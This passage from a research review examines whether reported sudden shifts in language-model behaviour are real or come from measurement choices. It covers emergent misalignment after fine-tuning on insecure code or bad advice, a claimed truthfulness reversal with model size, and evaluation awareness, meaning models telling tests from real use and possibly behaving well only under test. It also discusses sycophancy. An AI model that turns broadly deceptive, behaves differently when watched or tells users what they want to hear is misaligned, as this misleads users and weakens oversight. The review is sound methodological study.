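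This relationship was clearer when the models were tested on more questions. Zhang and her co-authors fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, which control how large the updates are at each stage. They looked for exceptions, pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss was also better aligned. With 24 questions about harmful topics, the largest gap in alignment within such a pair was 14 points on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions it was 1.5 points, and the correlation between loss and alignment rose from 0.44 to 0.84. The largest gap among many pairs is especially sensitive to noise, so with few questions the researchers could easily have mistaken a chance difference for a different kind of solution.

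They also asked whether a fine-tuned model gives its worst answers to the same questions as the pretrained model, before any safety training.

| Question set | Number of questions | Average correlation | Fine-tuned models with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 0.28 | 0 of 16 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 0.30 | 6 of 7 |
| General user questions | 1,414 | 0.30 | 3 of 5 |

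The average correlation barely changed, but the larger question sets made it detectable. At the 1 percent significance level the researchers used, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 with 24 questions but only 0.14 with 320. A researcher with the smallest set might wrongly conclude that the two models' answers were unrelated. With 1,414 questions, a correlation of 0.07 would be significant, so the two models that fell short of significance probably differ from the others.

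### What continuous scores show during training

Rao and colleagues write that alignment lacks a smooth, calibrated measure. Researchers can measure the probability of a misaligned answer without a judge, although calibration is still a problem. Betley and colleagues did this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five seeds. Every ten steps, they measured the log-probability of misaligned choices in multiple-choice questions and at single tokens that determine whether an answer is good or bad.

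This log-probability changed rapidly at first in models trained on either secure or insecure code. After about 40 steps, it kept rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code but leveled off or fell in those trained on secure code. The early change cannot be a sign of misalignment alone, since secure code caused it too. The later change looks gradual, but averaging over questions and seeds could hide jumps in individual ones.

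Nadaf used a similar score on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each question, he fixed one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, then calculated

margin = log-probability of the misaligned answer − log-probability of the aligned answer

and averaged it over the questions. The first training update on insecure code pushed this margin towards misalignment slightly more than the same code presented as teaching material. The difference had the expected sign on 69 percent of 75 questions. Differences between questions in how the first update affected the margin also predicted how far it had moved by step 20, and the relationship was almost the same at step 375. Much of the change specific to each question therefore seems to come very early, but the educational code raised the average margin too.

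The judge's ratings of these models did not show the original contrast between the two datasets. After 375 steps, misalignment was between 1.8 and 5.2 percent for the models trained on insecure code and between 4.5 and 8.0 percent for those trained on educational code.

### The format and choice of training examples

The same bad content can cause more or less misalignment depending on its format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment was lower with the code versions, with an average difference of 52.5 percent. Comparing insecure code with medical advice is therefore partly a comparison of formats.

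The test questions matter for a similar reason. Li's team used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 questions were to the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates the relationship for individual questions, because the researchers averaged ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Betley and colleagues found the same tendency when they asked models trained on insecure code to answer in Python code. The models became more misaligned, including some that had shown no misalignment before. The step at which a model first appears misaligned can therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the training data.

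Some training examples also contribute more to misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which gave a misalignment rate of 45 percent. They estimated each example's influence on misalignment, then removed 20 percent of the data and retrained the model, with 12 seeds for each way of choosing what to remove. Removing the most influential examples lowered the rate to 40 percent, while removing the least influential raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random 20 percent made little difference.

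Influence varied gradually across the examples. When the researchers divided the data into ten groups by estimated influence and trained on one group at a time, misalignment generally rose from the least influential group to the most. A few examples are therefore unlikely to trigger the whole change. But several influential examples in neighboring batches could still make one run change faster than another, so a sudden rise in a single run may reflect the order of its data.

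An apparent threshold in the amount of training data may partly reflect the number of updates. A random 5 percent of the examples produced about as much misalignment as the full dataset, while 1 percent produced little. But with 16 examples per update, 5 percent gives about 18 updates and 1 percent gives only about four, all while the learning rate was still rising to its maximum over the first ten updates. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1 percent produced most of the full effect. The least influential 1 percent still had little effect, so the choice of examples also matters.

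### The broad shift and its speed

There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and compared each model with its original version. Seven of the eight models became more misaligned overall, one of them only slightly. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the effect.

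Qwen3.8-27B was the exception, possibly because the adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase, but part of it may come from lost ability, since the model's scores on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. The experiment used one seed per combination, so it shows that the effect is widespread but doesn't show how much it varies between runs.

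The usual eight questions measured the overall size of the shift fairly well (their rank correlation with the larger benchmark was 0.84), but they were less good at showing which behaviors had changed. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models averaged zero on these questions, even though the training had made them more discriminatory. A flat curve on the eight questions can therefore hide a change that a broader test would detect.

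Other work supports the broad shift. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente) compared fine-tuning on insecure and secure code in four frontier models. Insecure code caused much larger changes in how consistently the models played assigned characters. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the method does not offer a way to teach that behavior without the broader misalignment.

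The evidence for a sudden transition is much weaker. Misalignment can develop within a few dozen updates, but models often learn quickly at the start of fine-tuning. The continuous scores do not show a long plateau followed by an abrupt change, although they do not rule out abrupt changes on individual questions or between the tested checkpoints.

To settle this, researchers could fine-tune one model on bad answers and, separately, on good answers matched for topic, format and length, with at least 20 seeds for each. They would save a checkpoint after each of the first hundred updates, because wider spacing could miss the whole rise. At each checkpoint, they would measure Nadaf's margin on several hundred questions, sample answers for a judge to rate, and record the full distribution of ratings. If the margin rose evenly while the share of ratings below 30 rose sharply, the cutoff would explain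 the apparent jump. If the margin itself jumped on many questions at once, and did so consistently across runs on bad answers but not on the matched good ones, the model itself would have changed suddenly.

Even an interval of one update between checkpoints can be too coarse to distinguish a steep change from a discontinuity. The researchers could repeat the runs with a tenth of the learning rate and about ten times as many updates and check whether the largest difference between neighboring checkpoints shrinks.

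## Truthfulness and model size: a claimed reversal at a critical scale

Amin (2026) claims in *Lying Is Just a Phase* that below a critical size, models in a family become less truthful as they get better at reasoning, and that above it truthfulness and reasoning improve together. Claims about how alignment changes with model size are hard to test because each data point is a separately trained model, and most model families have fewer than ten models.

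Amin compared public test scores for 63 models from 16 families, including eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, represents reasoning, and TruthfulQA represents truthfulness. For two neighboring sizes in a family,

local coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

If the HellaSwag score rises by 10 points and the TruthfulQA score falls by 2, the coupling is −0.2. The critical size is the model size at which the coupling changes from negative to positive.

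### What TruthfulQA measures in small models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The first answer counts as truthful, as would "No comment". Larger models were generally less truthful, but they did better when the researchers edited the questions into ordinary trivia. The fall in truthfulness therefore seems to come from learning popular falsehoods rather than from lying.

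Amin uses a multiple-choice version called MC1, in which a model gets a question right if it gives the best true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. Random guessing would score 22.6 percent, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists scores of 23.6 percent for LLaMA-7B and 24.6 percent for Llama-2-7B. The standard error with 817 questions is about 1.5 percentage points, so neither score is clearly better than guessing. Models can also score below chance if they prefer popular falsehoods, so a small fall could be due to learned misconceptions or to noise.

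The scoring rule can change the direction of the result. MC2, a continuous alternative to MC1, measures the share of probability a model gives to all the true answers. From LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B, MC1 rose by 1 point while MC2 fell by 3.5 points. Amin avoids mixing the two rules, but a reversal found with MC1 still needs checking with MC2.

### Ratios of small differences

Suppose that 10 percent of TruthfulQA answers change between right and wrong from one model size to the next, about equally in both directions. The standard error of the change in score is then about 1.1 points. If the standard error for HellaSwag is 0.5 points and the errors are independent, the measured coupling often has the wrong sign.

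| True change in HellaSwag | True change in TruthfulQA | True coupling | Chance of measuring the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | −2 | −0.25 | 3% |
| +8 | −1 | −0.13 | 18% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 20% |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 38% |

A small denominator also exaggerates the coupling. In the last row, errors of at most one standard error could produce measured changes of +0.1 and −1.6, which give a coupling of −16, or changes of +0.1 and +0.6, which give a coupling of +6.

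*Pythia* (2023) reports scores that show a similar reversal on two other tests. Across the three smallest models listed, scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, rise from 59.5 to 62.7 to 66.8 percent. Scores on LogiQA, a logic test, fall from 21.0 to 19.0 percent and then rise to 22.0 percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. The coupling between the tests (the change in LogiQA per point gained on PIQA) therefore goes from −0.6 to +0.7, although noise could easily explain both changes in LogiQA.

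Amin presents OLMo as independent confirmation of the transition. Between OLMo's 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, HellaSwag scores rise by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA stays at 31.1 percent, so the coupling is zero. With a standard error of 1.1 points for TruthfulQA, the coupling's 95 percent interval runs from about −0.16 to +0.16. Amin classes values below −0.1 as conflict and above +0.1 as cooperation, so OLMo could belong to either group. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the boundary they are supposed to confirm.

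### Where is the critical size?

Amin estimates a critical size of 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The interval extends past the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, so the data are compatible with no reversal in the family.

Across all eight Pythia models, including two above the supposed critical size, the correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores is −0.989, which also leaves little room for a reversal. A falling straight line explains 98 percent of the variation in TruthfulQA. Amin's project page, *The Hidden Alignment Transition in Language Model Scaling* (2026), instead gives −0.989 as the correlation before the transition. But only six Pythia models are below the critical size, and the same correlation among six models would have a p-value of about 0.0002, not the reported value of less than 0.00001.

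The project page also gives two formulas for the coupling, which imply different critical sizes. One is linear in the logarithm of model size and crosses zero at 2.3 billion parameters, and the other is an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at 10.6 billion. Amin gives 3.9 billion as the critical size for the S-shaped curve, but that is its midpoint, where the coupling is still −1.54. The page describes the change as a "crossover, not sharp transition".

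Estimates of the critical size for other families range from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, a factor of almost 60. Falcon's estimate uses only three models. If all three were equally truthful, noise alone would give the middle-sized one the lowest score a third of the time, which would look like a fall followed by a rise. OPT's critical size is about the size of its smallest model, so both scores should rise together throughout the family, but Amin reports a correlation of −0.43 between them.

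Phi and Qwen3 show no conflict at any size. Amin attributes this to carefully selected training data, which would move the critical size below the smallest model. That is possible, but a critical size is hard to disprove if it can fall outside the tested range.

Training matters as well as size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 29.5 percent for Gopher, which is four times as large. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) found that predictions of test scores improved by 3 to 28 percent when they took into account other design choices as well as model size and amount of training data.

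Pythia's loss follows a smooth power law with no sign of a transition. This does not rule out a reversal in truthfulness, because average loss can hide changes in individual skills. Random variation between seeds can also make scores fall and then recover, as in the counting experiments.

### Dividing both scores by width

Amin also divides both scores by the model's width, the length of its activation vectors. This turns the negative correlation positive in all five families tested, from −0.989 to +0.963 in Pythia. Amin concludes that narrow models lack room to express both abilities, but acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a spurious positive correlation.

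A hypothetical family shows how strong this effect can be.

| Relative width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag / width | TruthfulQA / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | 23 | 12.5 | 5.75 |
| 8 | 60 | 22 | 7.5 | 2.75 |

Dividing the two scores by width changes their correlation from −1 to +0.99. Both divided scores fall because width grows faster than either score changes. Amin's result therefore gives no reason to think that wider models are more truthful.

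### The supporting evidence

The best evidence for a reversal comes from pooling model families. Across families, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of −0.53 below the critical size and +0.91 above it. Neither sign changed when Amin left out one family at a time. This makes a general change in the relationship plausible, but some developers may train better models than others, which would raise both scores without any reversal within a family.

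An equation fitted to Pythia's scores on five tests also predicted the scores of Llama 2, a family left out of the fit, with an average error of 5.6 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for the best polynomial. This suggests that test scores are related in similar ways in different families. But the Llama 2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all above Pythia's estimated critical size, so their scores cannot show whether the relationship reverses at that size.

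Amin also compared activations on reasoning and truthfulness prompts, and found no attention heads with conflicting representations in 38 of 40 models. A head qualified as conflicting only if the cosine similarity was below −0.5 for more than half of the prompt pairs, so milder conflicts would not count.

A more direct experiment examined the output layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The similarity between the two kinds of representation fell from 0.725 before this layer to 0.639 after it, and replacing the layer with a wider one raised it to 0.805. In the models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the original output layer increased the similarity. This experiment avoids dividing small differences, but it puts the transition near 1 billion parameters, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model already past it, whereas the interval estimated from test scores starts at 2.9 billion.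 The 1-billion-parameter model also has 16 layers, while the next smaller and next larger Pythia models have 24, so its architecture may explain part of the result.

Finally, Amin steered three Pythia models towards truthfulness. This changed 60 percent of outputs in the smallest model, 30 percent in the middle one and 20 percent in the largest. These figures include every changed answer, whether or not the new answer was correct. In one example, the steered model responded to a logic question about penguins by calling the Antarctic a paradise for them.

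Research on honesty in newer models does not cover the sizes needed to test the claim. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between honesty and deception in everyday dilemmas. Reasoning before answering made open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters more likely to choose honesty, but the study included no models below 3.5 billion.

### Moral self-correction at 22 billion parameters

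Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) made an earlier claim about a critical size in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported that moral self-correction, the ability to give less biased answers when asked to, emerges at 22 billion.

One of their test questions is whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without enough information to tell. Without an instruction to avoid bias, the bias score stayed near zero in models below 22 billion parameters, then rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. At 175 billion parameters, an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the score by about 43 percent, and the same instruction combined with a request to reason first reduced it by about 84 percent. Smaller models could not improve much because they had almost no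 measured bias to correct. Their low scores don't show that they were fair, because a model that chooses the grandfather and the grandson equally often also scores zero.

This floor does not explain the results of a second test, which measured how closely models' choice of pronouns followed the share of women in each occupation. Without instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so all the models had room to improve, but only those with at least 22 billion parameters did so when instructed. In a third test, on law school admissions, the instruction first had an effect at 52 billion parameters. The critical size therefore depended on the test, even within one model family.

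Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, later put the threshold at 3.8 billion parameters. Their model of that size was Microsoft's Phi-3, which outperformed even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the bias questions, and they credit its safety training. Their smaller models were GPT-2 and OLMo, so the models on either side of the apparent threshold also differ in developer and training method. The two GPT-2 models scored around zero because they could not follow the answer format. The Phi-3 result shows that 22 billion parameters was not a general minimum, but it does not establish 3.8 billion as one.

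*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models were not morally sensitive and made poor use of feedback, and so questions whether these improvements reflect moral understanding.

### Evaluation awareness as a power law

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes tests might behave well only during them. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability follows a power law in model size, which would make it predictable.

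The researchers used 203 example prompts to find a direction in each layer's activations that separates tests from ordinary use. They then tried each direction on 400 other prompts and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than one of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. For each model, they plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5.

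Choosing the best layer slightly favors models with more layers. If the directions were useless and every layer's result were independent, the best result would differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 with 24 layers and about 0.08 with 80. The power law also cannot continue indefinitely, because the distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5. More seriously, the researchers excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing possible contamination of their training data.

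In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the test with more model sizes per family and also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. Relative depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
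| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

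The AUROC goes up and down in Qwen 2.5 and falls with size in Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.024 for a typical model. So the drop between Qwen's 3B and 7B models is probably real, but the difference between its 14B and 32B models could be noise. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

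These results contradict a universal power law, but they do not directly refute the trend in the original models, because Manek tested different generations of Gemma and Llama. Answers to the direct question also depend on the prompt, and accuracy near 50 percent may mean only that a model gives the same answer every time.

Manek emphasizes another apparent transition, in which the best layer moves from near the end of the network in smaller models to near the beginning in larger ones. Selecting a single best layer can exaggerate such a change. If an early and a late layer have AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75 in one model and 0.75 and 0.74 in the next, the best layer jumps across most of the network even though each AUROC changes by only 0.01. Plotting every layer's AUROC would show whether the information itself had moved.

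## What would make a claimed transition credible

The ten cases differ in what researchers varied, how the measurement misled them and how much of the reported jump was left after correction.

| Case | Control variable | Reported jump | Main distortion | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | Model size | Sudden ability to add | Exact-match scoring, coarse tests | Low but nonzero early scores, then a steep rise |
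| Multiple-choice exams | Model size, training | Scores leave chance abruptly | Unfamiliar answer format, one seed per size | A bend under continuous scores, two clusters of runs in small experiments |
| Grokking | Training step | Late jump in test accuracy | Logarithmic time axis, sometimes an accuracy threshold | A real delay, with gradual change inside the network |
| Copying and syntax | Training step | Ability appears between checkpoints | Widely spaced checkpoints, probability scale | A steep change tied to attention patterns |
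| Long puzzles | Puzzle size | Accuracy collapses | Small errors adding up over many moves | Failures on short puzzles and at a few hard steps |
| Prompt wording | Layout and phrasing | Swings of up to 76 points | Rigid scoring, unnoticed changes of task | Flips on questions where two answers nearly tie |
| Sampling temperature | Temperature | Phase transition in text | One text length, peaks that the softmax can produce alone | GPT-2 fluctuations that grow up to 512 words |
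| Steering | Steering strength | Thresholds and new modes | S-shaped probabilities, breakdown counted as behavior | Even change in log-odds, two kinds of answer at one strength |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning step | Sudden onset and recovery | Rating cutoff, eight questions, answer length | Broad and fast misalignment, but no demonstrated jump |
| Truthfulness | Model size | Reversal at a critical size | Ratios of small, noisy differences | A pattern across model families, not within one |

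No one in these cases showed a jump in a continuous score that stayed the same size as sampling became finer. The only certain discontinuities come from rules such as greedy decoding. But most of the cases still involved a real change, and in grokking, copying and syntax, researchers traced it to changes inside the network.

The cases also differ in how finely researchers can vary the quantity being tested. Temperature and steering strength can take any value, so researchers can always test another setting between two others. Each extra model size requires another training run. Puzzle sizes and prompt layouts change only in whole steps.

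### Why steepness alone proves nothing

Suppose a score y depends on the control variable x as y = f(x), and a researcher plots g(y) instead. Let g be smooth and strictly increasing, so that a higher y always gives a higher g(y). The slope of the new curve is

g′(f(x)) · f′(x)

The second factor is the slope of the original curve. The choice of g can make the first factor any positive number, so the researcher can make the curve as steep or flat as desired at any point. If f rises smoothly with no flat stretches, taking g to be the inverse of f produces a straight line. Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis has the same effect.

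In the following hypothetical example, one score rises steadily while another jumps between settings 3 and 4. Raising both to the tenth power is a smooth, strictly increasing rescaling, and it matches the formula p^L for exact-match scoring of a ten-token answer.

| Setting | Steady score, y | Steady score, y¹⁰ | Jumping score, y | Jumping score, y¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
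| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% | 90% | 35% |

The steady rise now looks like a flat stretch followed by a takeoff. The jump remains, because a strictly increasing function never gives two different inputs the same output. Its height changed from 40 to 35 points, and another rescaling could make it tiny. One therefore has to justify the scale to claim that a jump is large, but not to claim that it exists. The two scores also start and end at the same values, so testing only settings 1 and 5 would not distinguish them.

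Separate clusters of outcomes stay separate when the scores are rescaled. If every training run scores either below 10 percent or above 80 percent, no smooth, strictly increasing function can move a run into the gap. Two peaks in a histogram are weaker evidence than an empty gap, because compressing part of a scale can create a peak. A gap among ten runs may also fill in with a hundred.

The order of scores also stays the same, so a real fall followed by a rise is a reversal on every such scale. This holds only for rescaling the plotted number itself. Rescaling the score on each question before averaging can change which model is ahead. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer on each of two questions, and another assigns 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. The second model has the higher average probability, 0.55 against 0.5, but the lower average log-probability,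 −0.86 against −0.69.

The steepness of a transition becomes informative once there is a reason for the scale used to measure it. Log-odds suit steering experiments because, in the simplified theory, logits shift in proportion to steering strength. Plain rates are appropriate for estimating how many users will receive a harmful answer.

### What a finite experiment can settle

No experiment can prove a discontinuity, because a steep enough smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. However, finer sampling can refute a claimed discontinuity if it reveals intermediate scores where the jump should be.

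Anyone who claims a discontinuity should state and defend a limit on how steep the curve could be without a jump. Without that limit, collecting more data at random settings does not make it possible to tell a jump from a very steep curve. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, examined studies that look for a jump at a cutoff, such as the test score below which pupils have to attend summer school. If the possible curves include arbitrarily steep ones, a test that raises false alarms at most 5 percent of the time will also detect real jumps at most 5 percent of the time. Limiting the steepness removes this difficulty.

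Statisticians call many of the relevant methods change-point tests, but "change point" has more than one meaning. *Change Point Detection for Nonparametric Regression under Strongly Mixing Process* (2019) distinguishes a discontinuity within one curve from a point where one curve replaces another. A method that fits straight-line segments will also report a change point where a curve bends without jumping, as MMLU scores did when plotted against loss. The appropriate test for a claimed discontinuity assumes that the curve is smooth and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, as in *State-domain Change Point Detection for Nonlinear Time Series Regression* (2019).

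Even a suitable test can miss a jump. The method in *A Test for Jumps in Metric-Space Conditional Means* (2025) detects jumps only if they are large enough compared with the sampling noise nearby. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (2009) added artificial jumps at different places on a smooth curve, and its method was least likely to find them where the curve was steepest. An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, which is where researchers look for transitions.

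Finding where a transition happens is easier than showing that it is abrupt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* describes three ways to date a transition: the steepest point, the first score above a threshold, and the first bend in a line of three straight segments. All three give a date even for an ordinary S-curve. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) used a threshold to locate where AI agents fail as the state they have to track grows, and put the critical size at 14.04 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18.94 for GPT-4o mini. These sizes mark where each curve crosses the threshold and don't measure how abruptly it does so.

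### A precise transition that came from the probe

A precise, repeatable jump can still be weak evidence about language models. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged 96 tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one with a token sampled from its predictions given the neighbors on both sides. The ring froze at low temperatures, and the change matched a known type of phase transition from physics, with a critical temperature between 0.4343 and 0.4391.

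For four months, Vera Zúñiga mistook readings like this one for properties of the model. The frozen state turned out to be mostly one repeated token. At a temperature of 0.02, 81 of the 96 positions were line breaks, because the model's top prediction kept leading back to line breaks. Adding a start-of-text marker to the input cut the most common token's share from 74 to 24 percent. Models trained to fill in missing words, for which this procedure is more natural, showed no transition.

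Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition is an artifact of the probe. That is slightly too strong, because GPT-2 Medium did not freeze under the same procedure, so the model mattered too. But one extra token can largely remove the transition, so it is not a general fact about language models.

As a simple check, the paper proposes varying the model while keeping the procedure fixed, then doing the reverse. Another measurement on the same ring, which tracked how fast a one-token difference between two copies of the ring grew, passed the first half of this check. For Pythia-410M, the growth rate went from slightly negative at training step 256 to positive at step 512, with the procedure unchanged.

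### Ten criteria

1. Choose the scale in advance and give a reason for it. Otherwise the same data can look sudden or gradual as the researcher prefers. In the persona questionnaires, steering made the probability of an answer shoot up while its log-odds rose evenly.

2. Report a continuous score beside the practical one. The rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic showed how much an all-or-nothing score can hide, and Hong and Hong draw the lesson that researchers need continuous measures of a model's internals as well. Partial credit does not guarantee a gentle curve, however. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE-L-Sum, which gives credit for word sequences shared with reference texts, fell sharply as the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent.

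3. Test many settings near the jump. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports a 45 percent drop in the dimensionality of models' legal reasoning between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth one. A coarse sweep followed by closer testing saves effort, and *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling* (2009) belongs to a statistical literature on this strategy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* dated each ability by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, which takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. Halving works only if an ability stays once it has appeared, which the researchers checked.

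4. Use enough test items to see low rates, and draw them from many sources. No successes in n attempts still allows a true rate of about 3/n, as in the arithmetic tests. Related items add less information than their number suggests, as with the eight standard questions on emergent misalignment. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 math problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points if there were ten versions each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the correct score only 51 percent of the time.

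5. Keep the main comparison away from the floor and the ceiling. In the agent experiments, a ceiling made equal shifts in steering look like different sensitivities. Error bars also fail there. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual formula gives an error of zero if a model gets every question right or every question wrong, which makes a plateau look perfectly flat. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to 16 percent for 0 successes in 20. If a measure has no room to vary, the right verdict is that the data cannot decide, and Vera Zúñiga provides software that returns it.

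6. Train several seeds and show every result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, most three-layer models scored around 70 percent on the hardest sentences, while six-layer models mostly scored either 100 or 0. Seven successes and three failures would also average 70 percent. Small differences at the start can matter a great deal: *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a finding that changing one initial weight by 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as choosing all the weights again.

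7. Vary the temperature, the prompt, the judge and the cutoff. A change in the model should not depend on one arbitrary choice, and rigid scorers and rating cutoffs produced much of the apparent instability in the prompt and misalignment studies. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can backfire. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines true/false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

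8. Compare a smooth curve with a step on settings left out of the fit. A flexible formula can fit almost anything it has already seen. Bigelow and colleagues tested their smooth formula on left-out steering strengths, and a step fitted to the same data would provide a rival. Some of the left-out settings must lie on the rise, because both curves predict the plateaus equally well.

9. Run the same analysis on a system with a known answer. In the temperature studies, a model that drew words independently produced the same kind of peak as a real language model. Vera Zúñiga withdrew four conclusions, most of them after tests on systems whose behavior was already known. The control must match the experiment in size, too. A calibration with 512 cells and 200 rounds had wrongly seemed to validate measurements with 96 cells and 40 rounds.

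10. Move the jump by intervening on its supposed cause. Many things change at once during training, so timing alone is weak evidence. Inserting later attention patterns into an earlier Pythia checkpoint brought the copying ability forward. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also trained models to predict simple grid patterns called cellular automata. With long inputs the models made no progress, but they learned immediately once the researchers biased their attention towards the right positions.

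Most of these criteria have precedents in the works cited. This report's own proposals are to fix the scale beforehand, test whether a step fits held-out settings better than a smooth curve, and vary all four measurement choices together.

Few claims can meet all ten criteria. For example, nobody will train a frontier model ten times with different seeds. A claim that misses some criteria may still be true, but it should be narrower. One training run per model size can support the claim that those particular models differ greatly, but not that models in general acquire an ability at a certain size.

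### A worked design: agreeing with false claims

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose researchers suspect that it appears suddenly as they strengthen a steering vector. They could test this on an open model by having users state false beliefs and ask whether they are right.

The researchers write 600 false claims on different topics. As in the persona questionnaires, the matching answer is "Yes" in half of the prompts and "No" in the other half. They build the vector from separate texts and express its strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activations. Before collecting data, they choose log-odds as the main scale and fix the judge's instructions. They record two things at every strength:

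- the log-odds of the agreeing answer when the model must reply with one word
- the shares of free-form answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, that agree coherently, disagree coherently or are incoherent

A first sweep covers 11 strengths, with one free-form answer to each of 100 claims at every strength. Suppose the model agrees 5 percent of the time at one strength and 95 percent at the next. The Wilson interval for the lower rate runs from 2 to 11 percent.

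The researchers then test the midpoint with 100 new claims. An S-curve that is even in log-odds predicts 50 percent agreement there, and about 96 percent of the time the model would agree with between 40 and 60 of the claims. A single step predicts either 5 or 95 percent, so the model would usually agree with 1 to 10 claims or with 90 to 99. Twenty independent answers would almost be enough to tell the two apart. The other 80 are included in case some of the claims are related.

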